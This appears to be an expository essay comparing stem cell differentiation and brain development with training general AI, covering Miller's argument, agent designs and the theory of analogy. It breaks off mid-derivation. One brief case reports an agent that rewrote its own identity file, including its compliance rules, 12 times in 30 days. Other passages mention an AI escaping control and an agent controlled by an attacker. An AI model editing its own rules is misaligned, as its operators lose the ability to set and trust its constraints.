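# Stem cell and brain development analogies in expectations about general AI

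## Stem cells, deep learning and three meanings of "general"

Stem cell and brain development analogies compare living growth with machine learning, and people use them when they argue about what general AI will be like. General AI here means artificial intelligence that could take on most of the intellectual work people do, whereas a narrow system only plays chess or only reads X-rays. One version of the analogy compares a general AI model to a stem cell, and the further training that fits the model to a job to the stem cell turning into muscle or blood. Another compares training a model to the growth of a brain. People who reason this way, including Miller, who compared general AI with stem cells, draw conclusions about how useful or dangerous machines will become, and some end up expecting more of AI while others expect less.

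Judging such an argument takes a little cell biology, a little machine learning, and some care with the word "general".

### Stem cells and what becomes of them

A stem cell is a cell that can both copy itself and give rise to more specialised cells. It does no specialised job itself, which matters a good deal for the comparison with AI. *Stem Cell Basics*, a primer from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that a stem cell lacks the structures that let a heart muscle cell pump blood or a red blood cell carry oxygen.

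Biologists rank stem cells by potency, the range of cell types a cell can give rise to, so the term "stem cell" does not by itself imply an unlimited range. A pluripotent cell can become any cell type of the body. Such cells exist only briefly in nature. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (Thamodaran, K and colleagues, 2026) places the cluster from which researchers derive human embryonic stem cells between days four and seven after fertilisation. A multipotent cell can become only the cell types of one tissue or family. The usual example is the blood-forming stem cell of the bone marrow, which gives rise to red cells and the many kinds of white cell. According to *Stem Cell Basics*, biologists generally accept that it cannot produce nerve cells, although the primer also mentions disputed experiments in which adult stem cells from one tissue seemed to produce cells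 of another.

Differentiation is the process by which a cell becomes a specialised type and loses other options, usually without losing genes. Oregon State University's *Cellular Differentiation* explains that nearly all the cells of a body carry the same DNA, and that cell types differ in which genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and turn particular genes on or off. Differentiation happens in stages, guided by signals from the cell's own genes, from chemicals that other cells release and from contact with neighbouring cells. The DNA also acquires epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that restrict which genes the cell can use. A dividing cell passes these marks on to its daughter cells, so the pattern of gene activity continues after the signals that set it up have ended.

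For the first half of the twentieth century, most biologists thought that this pattern was permanent. *Mature cells can be reprogrammed to become pluripotent*, Frisén, Lendahl and Perlmann's scientific background to the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine, describes how that view was overturned. In the 1950s, Robert Briggs and Thomas King produced tadpoles by moving nuclei from frog embryo cells into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. The method failed with nuclei from more differentiated cells, and they concluded that differentiation changes a nucleus irreversibly. John Gurdon tried again with another frog species, using nuclei from the intestines of tadpoles, and in 1962 he reported a small number of swimming tadpoles. Further rounds of transplantation raised the yield considerably. His results showed that the nucleus of an intestinal cell still had what was needed to make a whole animal.

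In *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006) reprogrammed mouse cells without the egg that Gurdon had needed. They picked 24 genes that they thought might keep embryonic stem cells pluripotent and used viruses to carry them into mouse fibroblasts, a kind of connective tissue cell. No single gene had the effect, but all 24 together produced 22 colonies that survived a screening test, and several of those they kept growing looked like embryonic stem cells. By leaving out genes one at a time, they cut the list to ten and then to four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. Biologists now call these four the Yamanaka factors, and no two of them were enough on their own.

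Returning a specialised cell to a pluripotent state in the laboratory is called reprogramming. Very few of the treated cells convert, and Takahashi and Yamanaka found that those that did were similar but not identical to embryonic stem cells. Other laboratories have since skipped the pluripotent stage. The Nobel Prize background paper describes an experiment in which three transcription factors turned fibroblasts directly into neurons. Differentiated cells in the body generally do not switch type or revert, but in the laboratory they can do both. An analogy that requires differentiation to be irreversible in principle therefore relies on an outdated understanding of biology from 1955.

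Pluripotent cells can also be dangerous, because undifferentiated ones transplanted into an animal can grow into a teratoma, a benign tumour containing a jumble of different tissues. Yazdani Movahed, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Elimination of tumorigenic pluripotent stem cells from their differentiated cell therapy products*, trace the risk to the same features that make the cells useful, their ability to multiply without limit and to turn into any tissue. The full mechanism is unknown, but part of it seems to be that several genes that sustain pluripotency are also active in cancers. c-Myc is itself a cancer gene, and Thamodaran and colleagues report that about one in five of the early mice grown partly from c-Myc-reprogrammed cells developed tumours.

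The risk of a tumour also depends on how many cells are transplanted. In one experiment that Yazdani Movahed and colleagues review, 100,000 human embryonic stem cells produced teratomas in every mouse that received them, while 100 cells did so in 2 mice out of 30. The mice had deficient immune systems, which makes tumours more likely. Differentiating the cells before transplanting them greatly lowers the risk, but a few remaining undifferentiated cells can be enough to start a tumour.

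Knoepfler (2009), in *Deconstructing Stem Cell Tumorigenicity*, took seriously the idea that potency and danger are the same property. He pointed out that a standard test of pluripotency, injecting cells into a mouse to see whether a teratoma forms, is also a test for tumours. He also noted that cells within a single culture differ in whether they can form tumours at all, which suggests that one property can occur without the other.

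Genes lay down a brain's basic layout, and experience then refines it. Neuroscientists call the capacity to go on changing through experience plasticity, and *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* describes it as especially high during certain windows after birth. During these windows, called critical periods, the brain needs a particular kind of experience, which no longer has the same effect afterwards. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes the classic example, in which covering one eye of a young cat weakened that eye's connections in the visual cortex, whereas visual experience after the critical period had limited influence on the wiring.

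### How engineers train a general model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every possible next fragment of a word).

At first the weights are random and the probabilities are useless. Training improves them by gradient descent. The training program shows the network a piece of real text and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the network predicted it. For next-word prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program then works out,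 for each weight *w*, how much the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and every weight moves a small step against it:

new *w* = *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Any grammar the network learns is a by-product of many small corrections, since nobody writes grammatical rules into it.

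Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns from broad data, usually by predicting missing or next pieces of it. The data already contain the answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by filling in words that its developers had blanked out of sentences, and the GPT models learned by predicting the next word. The result of pretraining is a base model, which developers have not yet trained further for a particular use. A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

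Developers and users have two main ways of getting such a model to do a particular job. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, on narrower data or for a particular behaviour, again by gradient descent, which changes its weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task in the input, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model performs it by continuing the text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could perform tasks from a prompt alone, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated.

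That report, written by a large group at Stanford University, also gave the field the name "foundation model". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, which generally need no labels, and can then adapt it to "a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning uses that come after pretraining. The definition thus depends on what people can turn the model into. Bommasani and colleagues considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid the fact that these systems were unfinished and still needed adaptation. The group held a tournament to choose from a long list of names. One candidate was "pluripotent model", according to Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021).

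### Breadth, learning ability and adaptability

When someone calls an AI system general, they may mean any of three things.

Breadth is how many tasks a system can do now. GPT-3 was fairly broad. Bommasani and colleagues say it did passably on a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

Learning ability is how well a system picks up new tasks while in use. Suppose a user invents a card game, types out the rules and starts to play. A system with high learning ability plays badly in the first round but decently by the fifth, without an engineer retraining it.

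Adaptability is how easily further training can fit a system to new tasks. BERT, for example, can do little more than fill in blanks with pretraining alone. Yet by 2021, as Bommasani and colleagues observed, almost all the leading language-processing systems were adaptations of BERT or of a few similar models.

BERT shows that a system can be very adaptable but have little breadth. An office software suite, by contrast, can do hundreds of things but cannot learn a new task through exposure to it.

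Prompting is harder to classify. Bommasani and colleagues count it as a kind of adaptation, which is reasonable for their purpose but blurs the three senses of "general". Reserving "adaptability" for changes to the weights is clearer. A successful response to a prompt is then evidence of breadth if the model could already do the task, and of learning ability if the model learned something from the prompt. It is often hard to tell which happened, because outsiders seldom know exactly what the training data contained.

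The same distinctions apply to the stem cell. It has almost no breadth, because it cannot pump blood, carry oxygen or do any of the body's other specialised work. It also lacks learning ability in the relevant sense. A stem cell cannot work temporarily as a heart muscle cell and then return to being a stem cell, which is roughly what a prompted model does when a user closes one conversation and opens another. It takes on a function only by differentiating, and then it is no longer the cell it was. A stem cell is general only in the third sense, adaptability, and a pluripotent cell has more of that than almost anything else in biology.

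Readers can easily miss a shift from one sense of "general" to another. A present-day chatbot that writes code and translates contracts already has breadth, before anyone specialises it further. A writer who calls it general for that reason, and then reasons about it as though it were an undifferentiated cell, has changed the meaning of the word partway through the argument.

### Source, target and mapping

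An analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to reason about another thing, the target. Its mapping specifies which part of the source stands for which part of the target. In the stem cell analogy, the source is a pluripotent cell and its descendants, and the target is a general AI model and the systems that developers build from it. The pluripotent cell stands for the base model, differentiation for fine-tuning, and the specialised cell for the fine-tuned model.

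The mapping between stem cells and deep learning models is incomplete. Differentiation changes which genes are active but leaves the genome unchanged, while fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The weights could correspond to the genome or to the epigenetic marks, but either choice leaves something in the cell without a counterpart in the model. This doesn't invalidate the analogy, because experiments can still test whether fine-tuning closes off options as differentiation does. But two people can agree that a model "is like a stem cell" and have different mappings in mind.

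In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington compared development to marbles rolling from a mountain top into valleys. Each marble is a cell, the summit is the undifferentiated state, and each valley is a specialised cell type. Marbles do not roll uphill, and the picture suited the belief that specialised cells could not return to the undifferentiated state. Gurdon's tadpole results appeared five years later and, according to the Nobel Prize paper, took considerable time to be broadly accepted.

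Teachers of machine learning explain gradient descent with almost the same picture as Waddington's, a ball rolling down through a landscape of hills and valleys. Height stands for prediction error in their picture, but in Waddington's it stands for how unspecialised and unstable a cell is. A base model is already far downhill after pretraining, while the pluripotent cell, its supposed counterpart, is still at the top. The resemblance between the drawings could easily mislead a reader into thinking that training and differentiation must be the same kind of process.

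## What has been compared with a stem cell, and what people were led to expect

People have compared stem cells to a whole general AI, a few components inside a language model, and the software around a model. Miller concluded from the comparison that developers should build almost no general systems, while some software designers used the pluripotent cell as a blueprint for better ones.

### General AI as a pluripotent cell

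Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made his comparison in a comment on Karl von Wendt's essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. The essay proposes developing powerful narrow systems instead of general AI, usually abbreviated AGI (artificial general intelligence). Von Wendt had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but he thought six months was far too short.

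Von Wendt argues that a general AI could probably improve itself, and that the resulting superintelligence would have the combined abilities of every narrow system, plus some that no collection of narrow systems could match. Nobody knows how to make such a system pursue goals that are good for people, which researchers call the alignment problem, and he suspects that no one will ever be able to prove they have done it. He thinks narrow systems avoid this problem because they do not need a picture of the world that includes themselves, and without one they will not try to gain power or protect themselves. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He values it well above the language models that get most of the attention. He concedes that narrow AI could help people build weapons, that somebody could train a military system to seek power, and that many narrow systems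 working together might start to behave like a general one.

Miller liked the essay and suggested that cell differentiation might clarify it. In his comparison, a pluripotent stem cell is "kind of" a general AI because it can turn into any tissue, and differentiated cells are narrow AIs. He wrote that stem cells are especially likely to become cancers that kill the whole body, so most of them commit to a cell type early in fetal development. A committed cell can become fewer cell types, it can copy itself only a limited number of times, and its gene regulation limits which of the body's proteins it makes. Committed cells are less dangerous and, as neurons, red blood cells or bone-forming cells, much more useful. Miller does not say what cancer stands for, but since he was responding to an essay about uncontrollable AI, it presumably stands for a general AI that escapes control.

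The comment lowers expectations of general AI by making it look dangerous and not very useful, and it raises expectations of narrow AI.

The claim about usefulness is hard to reconcile with von Wendt's description of general AI. A pluripotent cell is useless until it differentiates because it has adaptability but no breadth. Von Wendt's general AI has enormous breadth, and he says it would be more capable than any set of narrow systems. He wants to do without it because he considers it dangerous. A reader who accepts his description therefore cannot use the stem cell's lack of function as an argument against building general AI.

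Specialised cells and narrow AI systems also have different origins. Every neuron and blood cell in a body descends from pluripotent cells in the embryo, so the body can only produce its safe specialists from dangerous generalists. Von Wendt's narrow systems don't develop from a general one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins from the start, and nobody had to build a general AI first. Taken literally, the analogy would imply building a general AI and then specialising copies of it, which is close to the opposite of what Miller and von Wendt want.

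Commitment also limits how much a cell can copy itself, which is part of what keeps a differentiated cell from becoming a tumour. A narrow AI model has no such limit, because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy as freely as a general one. Narrow systems may still turn out to be safer, but it would have to be for some other reason.

### One general-purpose cell for 150 million narrow ones

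Miller then put a number on evolution's caution. An adult human body has over 30 trillion cells, he wrote, and only about 200,000 of them are stem cells, held in reserve mostly in the bone marrow. His division is correct:

30,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 150,000,000

This gives about 150 million specialised cells for each general-purpose one, a ratio that Miller calls evolutionarily prudent. He did not recommend copying it for AI, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of generations to deal with the risk of cancer and AI developers have not. He would keep the number of general AIs close to zero for every million narrow ones until people have a much better idea of what they are doing.

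The figure of 200,000 looks like an estimate for blood-forming (haematopoietic) stem cells alone. The British Society for Haematology's *Study discovers ten times more haematopoietic stem cells than previously thought* describes one such estimate. Henry Lee-Six of the Wellcome Sanger Institute and his colleagues grew 140 colonies from the blood stem cells of a healthy 59-year-old man and sequenced the whole genome of each colony. They then adapted capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. An ecologist tags some fish in a lake, releases them and later nets a second batch. The smaller the share of tagged fish in that batch, the larger the estimated population. In the man's blood, mutations served as the tags, because a stem cell passes its mutations on to all its descendants. The team estimated that 50,000 to 200,000 stem cells were making white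 blood cells at any one time, about ten times as many as earlier estimates had suggested.

*Decreasing Clonal Diversity with Age in Human Hematopoiesis* (2022), a post on the blog Fight Aging!, reports a later study that used the genomes of 3,579 blood stem cells from ten people, ranging from newborns to the elderly. The study estimated that adults under 65 have 20,000 to 200,000 of these stem cells.

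Miller's 200,000 is at the top of both ranges. With 50,000 stem cells the same division gives 600 million to one, and with 20,000 it gives 1.5 billion to one. The ratio would have been roughly ten times as large before the study of the 59-year-old as after it, although how bodies deal with cancer had not changed.

The kind of cell is a bigger problem than the count. Blood-forming stem cells are multipotent, and a closer AI counterpart might be a model that reads every sort of medical scan, which few people would call general AI. Miller's comparison is about pluripotent cells, but a healthy adult has practically none, so a ratio for them would have no finite value. If multipotent cells count as general, the stem cells of the gut, skin and muscles must be counted too, which makes the ratio smaller.

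Miller therefore takes the danger from pluripotent cells and the number from blood-forming stem cells. The teratomas in the mouse experiments grew from pluripotent cells that researchers had cultured and injected. Some leukaemias do begin in blood-forming stem cells, but that is little evidence on whether a cell is more dangerous when it can become more cell types.

A small reserve of stem cells isn't necessarily a sign of caution, either. One stem cell can have an enormous number of descendants, so a body may keep only a few because a few are enough to replace worn-out blood cells. Without support from the ratio, Miller's advice to build hardly any general AI depends on von Wendt's argument about control, which doesn't involve cells.

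### Attention heads and agent cores

In 2021 Han He and Jinho Choi applied the name "stem cells" to certain attention heads in a language model, the components that determine how much the model's treatment of each word draws on the surrounding words. They proposed that these heads are naturally suited to many tasks, but that training on all those tasks at once changes the same heads in conflicting ways and leaves them worse at each. Their hypothesis is a reason to expect less from training one model on many tasks together, though it implies little about general AI as a whole.

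By 2026 software designers were modelling AI agents on the stem cell. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan, use tools such as databases, and work through a task in several steps. In *STEM Agent*, Shen and Shen (2026) criticize most agent software for committing too early to one way of communicating with other programs, one way of connecting to tools and one fixed picture of its users. They propose an undifferentiated core that takes on particular connections, tools and types of memory, as a stem cell takes on a particular function.

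The agent also acquires skills, which mature in stages that Shen and Shen name after those of a developing cell. A skill is a stored plan of action together with the conditions that trigger it. When at least three past episodes share a pattern of actions, and the same topic words appear in at least half of them, the program saves the pattern as a progenitor, the term for a cell that is becoming a specialised type. After three successful uses, with a success rate of at least 60 per cent, the skill becomes committed, and the agent can run the stored plan without reasoning through the task again. After ten successes, the skill is mature and takes priority over others. The program deletes a skill that has succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time over ten or more uses, which Shen and Shen call apoptosis, the term for programmed cell death.

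"Committed" here means nearly the reverse of what it means in biology, where a committed cell has lost options. A committed skill is one that has passed a reliability test, and it gives the agent an additional option, because requests that match no skill still go through the full process of reasoning and planning.

The stem cell's ability to renew itself does carry over, since the core of STEM Agent stays general while its collection of skills grows. Miller treated the pluripotent cell as something to keep in very small numbers, but Shen and Shen admire its flexibility and expect an agent built on the same principle to handle a wider range of work.

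Shen and Shen's agent passed all 413 of their software tests in under three seconds, but these tests check whether components behave as specified. Their comparison with rival agent software is a list of features, and they acknowledge that they did not run a benchmark of whether the agent completes whole tasks. Nobody can yet tell, therefore, whether skills that mature in stages work better than a plain list of saved plans.

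### One genome, many roles

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, starts from the genome instead of the stem cell. A model's weights stand for the genome. The instructions and retrieved documents that the model receives stand for the epigenetic marks, and the agent's role, such as coder, reviewer or planner, stands for the cell type. A developer can make a coder and a reviewer from the same weights by giving them different instructions, much as a body makes neurons and liver cells from the same DNA. In Banu's notation:

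*O* = *f*(*W*, *E*, *Q*)

Here *O* is the agent's output, *W* the weights, *E* the instructions and documents, and *Q* the user's question. Banu suggests that putting a guide to SQL, a database language, into *E* silences most of the model's other knowledge, such as poetry and history, and makes it a database specialist. That is probably too strong, because a model with an SQL guide in its input can usually still write a poem if asked, whereas a neuron cannot take over the work of a liver cell.

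In this mapping, the base model corresponds to DNA rather than a cell, and prompting corresponds to differentiation. Banu compares retraining to mutation, so fine-tuning, which would look like differentiation if the base model were a stem cell, is instead a change to the DNA.

Banu acknowledges limits to the comparison. A body cannot undo a cell division, but starting another agent takes few resources and can be reversed. Agents work in milliseconds rather than the hours or days that development takes, and they have positions only in a network of connections, not physical places in a body. A differentiated cell rarely changes type, and an agent of Banu's design also keeps its role for as long as it runs. But Banu lists irreversibility among the features that do not carry over, because a developer who wants a different role can start a new agent with different instructions.

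Banu's software includes critical periods, learning windows that close permanently as an agent matures, and it can withhold a tool until the agent reaches a certain stage. It also limits the capabilities of each group of agents, so that an agent controlled by an attacker cannot exceed its group's permissions. Miller describes gene regulation as placing similar limits on a cell's proteins. However, a programmer could put the same limit on a general model as on a specialised one, so the protection does not depend on specialisation.

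Banu also gives the comparison a mathematical form. The central object is a polynomial functor, which in this setting is a compact description of what a device can put out and what it can take in next:

*P*(*y*) = Σ *y*^(*I*ₒ), summed over every output *o* in *O*

*O* is now the set of possible outputs, *I*ₒ is the set of inputs that the device can accept after producing output *o*, and *y* is only a placeholder. A gene's outputs are proteins, and its inputs are the transcription factors that regulate it. An agent's outputs are messages or actions, and its inputs are observations. Genes and the abilities of agents therefore have the same form, but so does a vending machine that shows a price and waits for coins, then shows a menu and waits for a button press.

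Banu grants that the match holds by construction, and does not claim that genes and agents share a mechanism or fail in the same ways. A shared form may justify trying a design idea from biology, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to behave like a cell in any respect that the notation leaves out.

The borrowed ideas have had mixed success. Banu reports that checks on an agent's stored state repaired corrupted data in every trial. But search methods modelled on evolution did no better than a simple method based on random changes, and a single capable model often produced better work than a chain of several stages.

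In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) places the unspecialised cell earlier in a model's development. Jeong proposes a kind of medicine for AI, with diagnoses and treatments, and compares training with the growth of an embryo. In this comparison, a network with random weights becomes a specialised system through learning, just as a fertilised cell becomes a complex organism through differentiation. On this view, a base model has already differentiated by the end of pretraining. Jeong counts further fine-tuning as a treatment and compares full fine-tuning with chemotherapy.

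Jeong also treats a model's weights as its DNA. This is hard to reconcile with the embryo analogy, because training changes the weights while development leaves DNA unchanged. Jeong suggests that developers organise a model's weights into genomic, developmental and plastic layers. That might ease the conflict, since one layer could stay fixed while others changed, but it does not describe how training works now.

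One of Jeong's cases also complicates the idea that an agent has a stable cell type. An agent on the OpenClaw platform had an identity file that set out its character and rules. According to Jeong, the file changed 14 times in 30 days. The human operator made two of the changes, and the agent made the other 12, which included rewriting its own rules on compliance. Its weights did not change. Banu's account, in which a role lasts until a developer starts a new agent, does not cover an agent that can edit its own instructions.

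### Base models and fine-tuning

Perhaps the most natural reading treats the base model as the pluripotent cell and fine-tuning as differentiation. This can raise or lower expectations. Readers who think mainly of the many kinds of cell a stem cell can become will expect one expensive base model to yield cheap specialists for almost any purpose, while those who think mainly of what a cell loses as it differentiates will expect every specialist to lose its other abilities and to be hard to turn back into a general model.

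A developer who fine-tunes a copy of a base model still has the original and can go back to it if the copy turns out badly. An embryo has no such reserve, because its pluripotent cells turn into the body. Even if fine-tuning were completely irreversible, a developer who had kept the base model would lose only the time and money spent on fine-tuning.

### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Stem cell or other starting point | Specialised cell | What does the specialising | Effect on expectations |
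|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | General AI | Narrow AI | No clear counterpart, since developers build narrow systems directly | Down for general AI, up for narrow AI |
| He and Choi | Attention heads suited to many tasks | Heads trained for one task | Training on that task | Down for training on many tasks at once |
| Shen and Shen | Undifferentiated agent core | Connections, tools and mature skills | Configuration and experience in use | Up for flexible agents |
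| Banu | Shared weights, as the genome | Agent with a role | Instructions and retrieved documents | Up for getting many specialists from one model |
| Jeong | Network with random weights, as a fertilised cell | Trained model | Training | Little change for ability, up for disorders that need treatment |
| Base model as stem cell | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning | Up for range, down for what specialists keep |

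The same fact about cells can lead to different expectations, depending on what is being compared with a stem cell. In the body, a specialised cell generally does not turn into another type. Miller finds this reassuring because it suggests that narrow AI will stay narrow. A company that fine-tunes a base model might find it discouraging, since it suggests that a customer service model will be hard to turn into anything else. On Banu's mapping it hardly matters, because new instructions give the same weights a new role. Miller could agree with Shen and Shen about all of stem cell biology and still disagree with them about whether general systems should be built.

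## How to turn an analogy into predictions that can fail

It is hard to say whether Miller or the designers of STEM Agent are right about general systems, because the statement that general AI is like a stem cell does not rule out any particular result. To test it, somebody has to say which fact about cells should also hold for AI, why it should, and what an experiment would find if it did not. That takes six steps:

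1. Write the mapping, listing which part of the cell stands for which part of the AI system.
2. Name the relation that should carry over, such as "specialising closes off other options".
3. Name the cause that produces this relation in cells.
4. Ask whether AI models have the same cause, or one that does the same job.
5. List the known differences and check whether any of them interferes with that cause.
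6. State a prediction, with a way to measure it and a result that would count against it.

These questions are not a formula, and one may not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has produced an acceptable set of rules for valid inferences by analogy, although people have studied them since Aristotle.

### Why counting similarities doesn't work

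The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote analogies out as tables in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces the simplest one, which compares the Earth with the Moon for someone wondering whether humans might live there. The stem cell analogy fits the same layout:

| | Earth | Moon | Pluripotent cell | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
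| Positive analogy (shared) | spherical | spherical | can give rise to many specialists | can give rise to many specialists |
| Negative analogy (different) | atmosphere | no atmosphere | has to become one type to do a job | can do several jobs with the same weights |
| Neutral analogy (unknown) | humans | ? | specialising closes off other options | ? |

An argument by analogy uses known similarities between two things to infer a further one. Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to make that inference, because it can give absurd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" works among swans the way "has the same length as" works among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same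 colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

Hesse therefore required a causal connection, within each column, between the shared features and the feature in question. In her table, the one difference matters far more than the one similarity, because whether humans can live somewhere depends heavily on air and very little on being spherical. She also rejected an analogy once people found that the target lacked something essential to the source. For example, physicists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. A fluid keeps its total quantity as it flows, but by the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat does not, because it can turn into mechanical work and back.

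The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explained why some similarities seem to matter much more than others. She distinguished features, which belong to one object, from relations, which connect two or more. Comparing a battery to a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something else, not because both tend to be cylindrical. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they compare an atom with the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but not the fact that it is hotter, because mass, attraction and orbits all depend on one another.

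A stem cell and a base model both start out unspecialised, but this is a shared feature, and an argument about AI needs a relation, such as "becoming one type causes the loss of the others".

Gentner was describing how people understand analogies, and she called whether to accept one "a separate matter". In her studies, people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had listed the most relations. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults also judge an analogy to be sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations. A well-constructed analogy can therefore be persuasive even if its conclusion is false.

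The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which the closer analogy gives weaker support for its conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might be able to live on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did, but ancient Mars was more likely to have supported life because cold makes life harder.

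### From a cause in cells to a fact about models

*By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) sets two conditions for a good analogical argument. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature being inferred. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there is some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

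In geometry, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this suggestion, a mathematician would check whether each assumption in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than how much a box looks like a rectangle. For stem cells, the equivalent of the proof is the biological mechanism, so anyone who argues from differentiation to fine-tuning needs to know how differentiation works.

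The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme, however elaborate, can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that a fact about the particular case has to justify each inference. When Galileo pointed his telescope at the Moon, he saw bright points appear in the dark part, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, and he concluded that the Moon has mountains. Norton thinks the Earth was only a convenient illustration, because Galileo's conclusion depended on the fact that the patterns on the Moon were shadows cast by straight rays of light. Galileo could just as well have thought of someone turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, with the tip of the nose lighting up first.

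Engineers treat analogies as facts to measure. The Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, compares how a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls with how it loses heat to them. Its exact form is

*f* / 8 = *St*

where *f* measures friction and *St*, the Stanton number, measures the transfer of heat. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation would let an engineer work out the heat transfer without measuring it. Norton reports that it holds, roughly, for gases in turbulent flow and fails for smooth flow and for liquids. Nobody had to settle how similar heat and momentum are in general. An analogy between cells and models could have the same fate, holding for small networks, say, and failing for large ones.

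The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody yet knows whether source and target share any underlying regularity. This is usually the case when someone first meets a new analogy about AI. Bartha's conditions are more useful at that stage because they help to decide whether the analogy is worth testing. Norton's approach is the better guide to what to believe after the test. Once researchers have fine-tuned some models and measured what the models lost, those measurements are the evidence, and the comparison with cells adds nothing more.

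An analogy can lead to a correct prediction even when no known cause connects the observed similarities to the predicted one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they might attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected this property with the other twelve, and he sensibly wrote, "Let the experiment be made." His prediction turned out to be right.

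### Yudkowsky's objection, and the case for guessing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, criticized reasoning by analogy in two blog posts in 2008. In one, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he made fun of AI designers who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because the brain is also a network of neurons, and pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. A computer chip can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the circuits would do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads on an abacus. He wanted AI designers to explain, without mentioning the brain, how their systems would produce intelligence.

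Yudkowsky (2008), in *Failure by Analogy*, added the test of asking how shocked you could justifiably be if the prediction failed. An astronomer would have good reason to be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, because physicists have precisely confirmed the theory that predicts its path. Someone who expects house prices to rise because they have not fallen for twenty years would have no good reason to be shocked if they didn't rise. By this test, a biologist could justifiably be shocked to see a neuron in a healthy brain turn into a liver cell, but biology alone would not justify shock if a fine-tuned model kept all its old abilities.

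Several readers defended analogies as a source of ideas. One commenter, derekz, described them as "great guess generators" whose results need checking by other means, and another thought it had been reasonable to try flapping wings in a flying machine, since birds fly that way. *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected to the distinction between surface and deep similarities. A hammer and a mask may have similar texture and colours, which is a superficial similarity if you want to know how much effort it takes to carry the hammer around, but the right one to consider if you want to hang it on a wall.

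Yudkowsky accepts analogies in mathematics because a mathematician who gets an idea from one theorem can then prove the next theorem independently. An experiment can provide a similar independent check on an analogy about AI, so his objection is strongest against people who point out a resemblance but don't test it.

Yudkowsky's own example has also become less convincing. He compared building a neural network and expecting it to think with building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. A later commenter wrote that the passage "has aged poorly", and it has, since neural networks are now the basis of the most capable AI systems. Building something that resembled the brain was a much better guess than he allowed, though he was right that the resemblance guarantees nothing. Nobody could have learned from it which networks would work or how to train them.

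### Specialising, undoing it, and starting late

The stem cell analogy yields five predictions about AI, and the first four treat fine-tuning as differentiation.

The first prediction is that specialising narrows a system. In a cell, epigenetic marks do this by closing off the genes for other types. Fine-tuning would do something similar if it changed weights that the model's other abilities depend on, while nothing in the training penalised the damage. Suppose that *A* is the model's loss on a task it can already do and *B* is its loss on the fine-tuning data. For a small step of gradient descent on *B*, the effect on the old task is approximately

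change in *A* ≈ −η × Σ (∂*A*/∂*w*) × (∂*B*/∂*w*), summed over every weight

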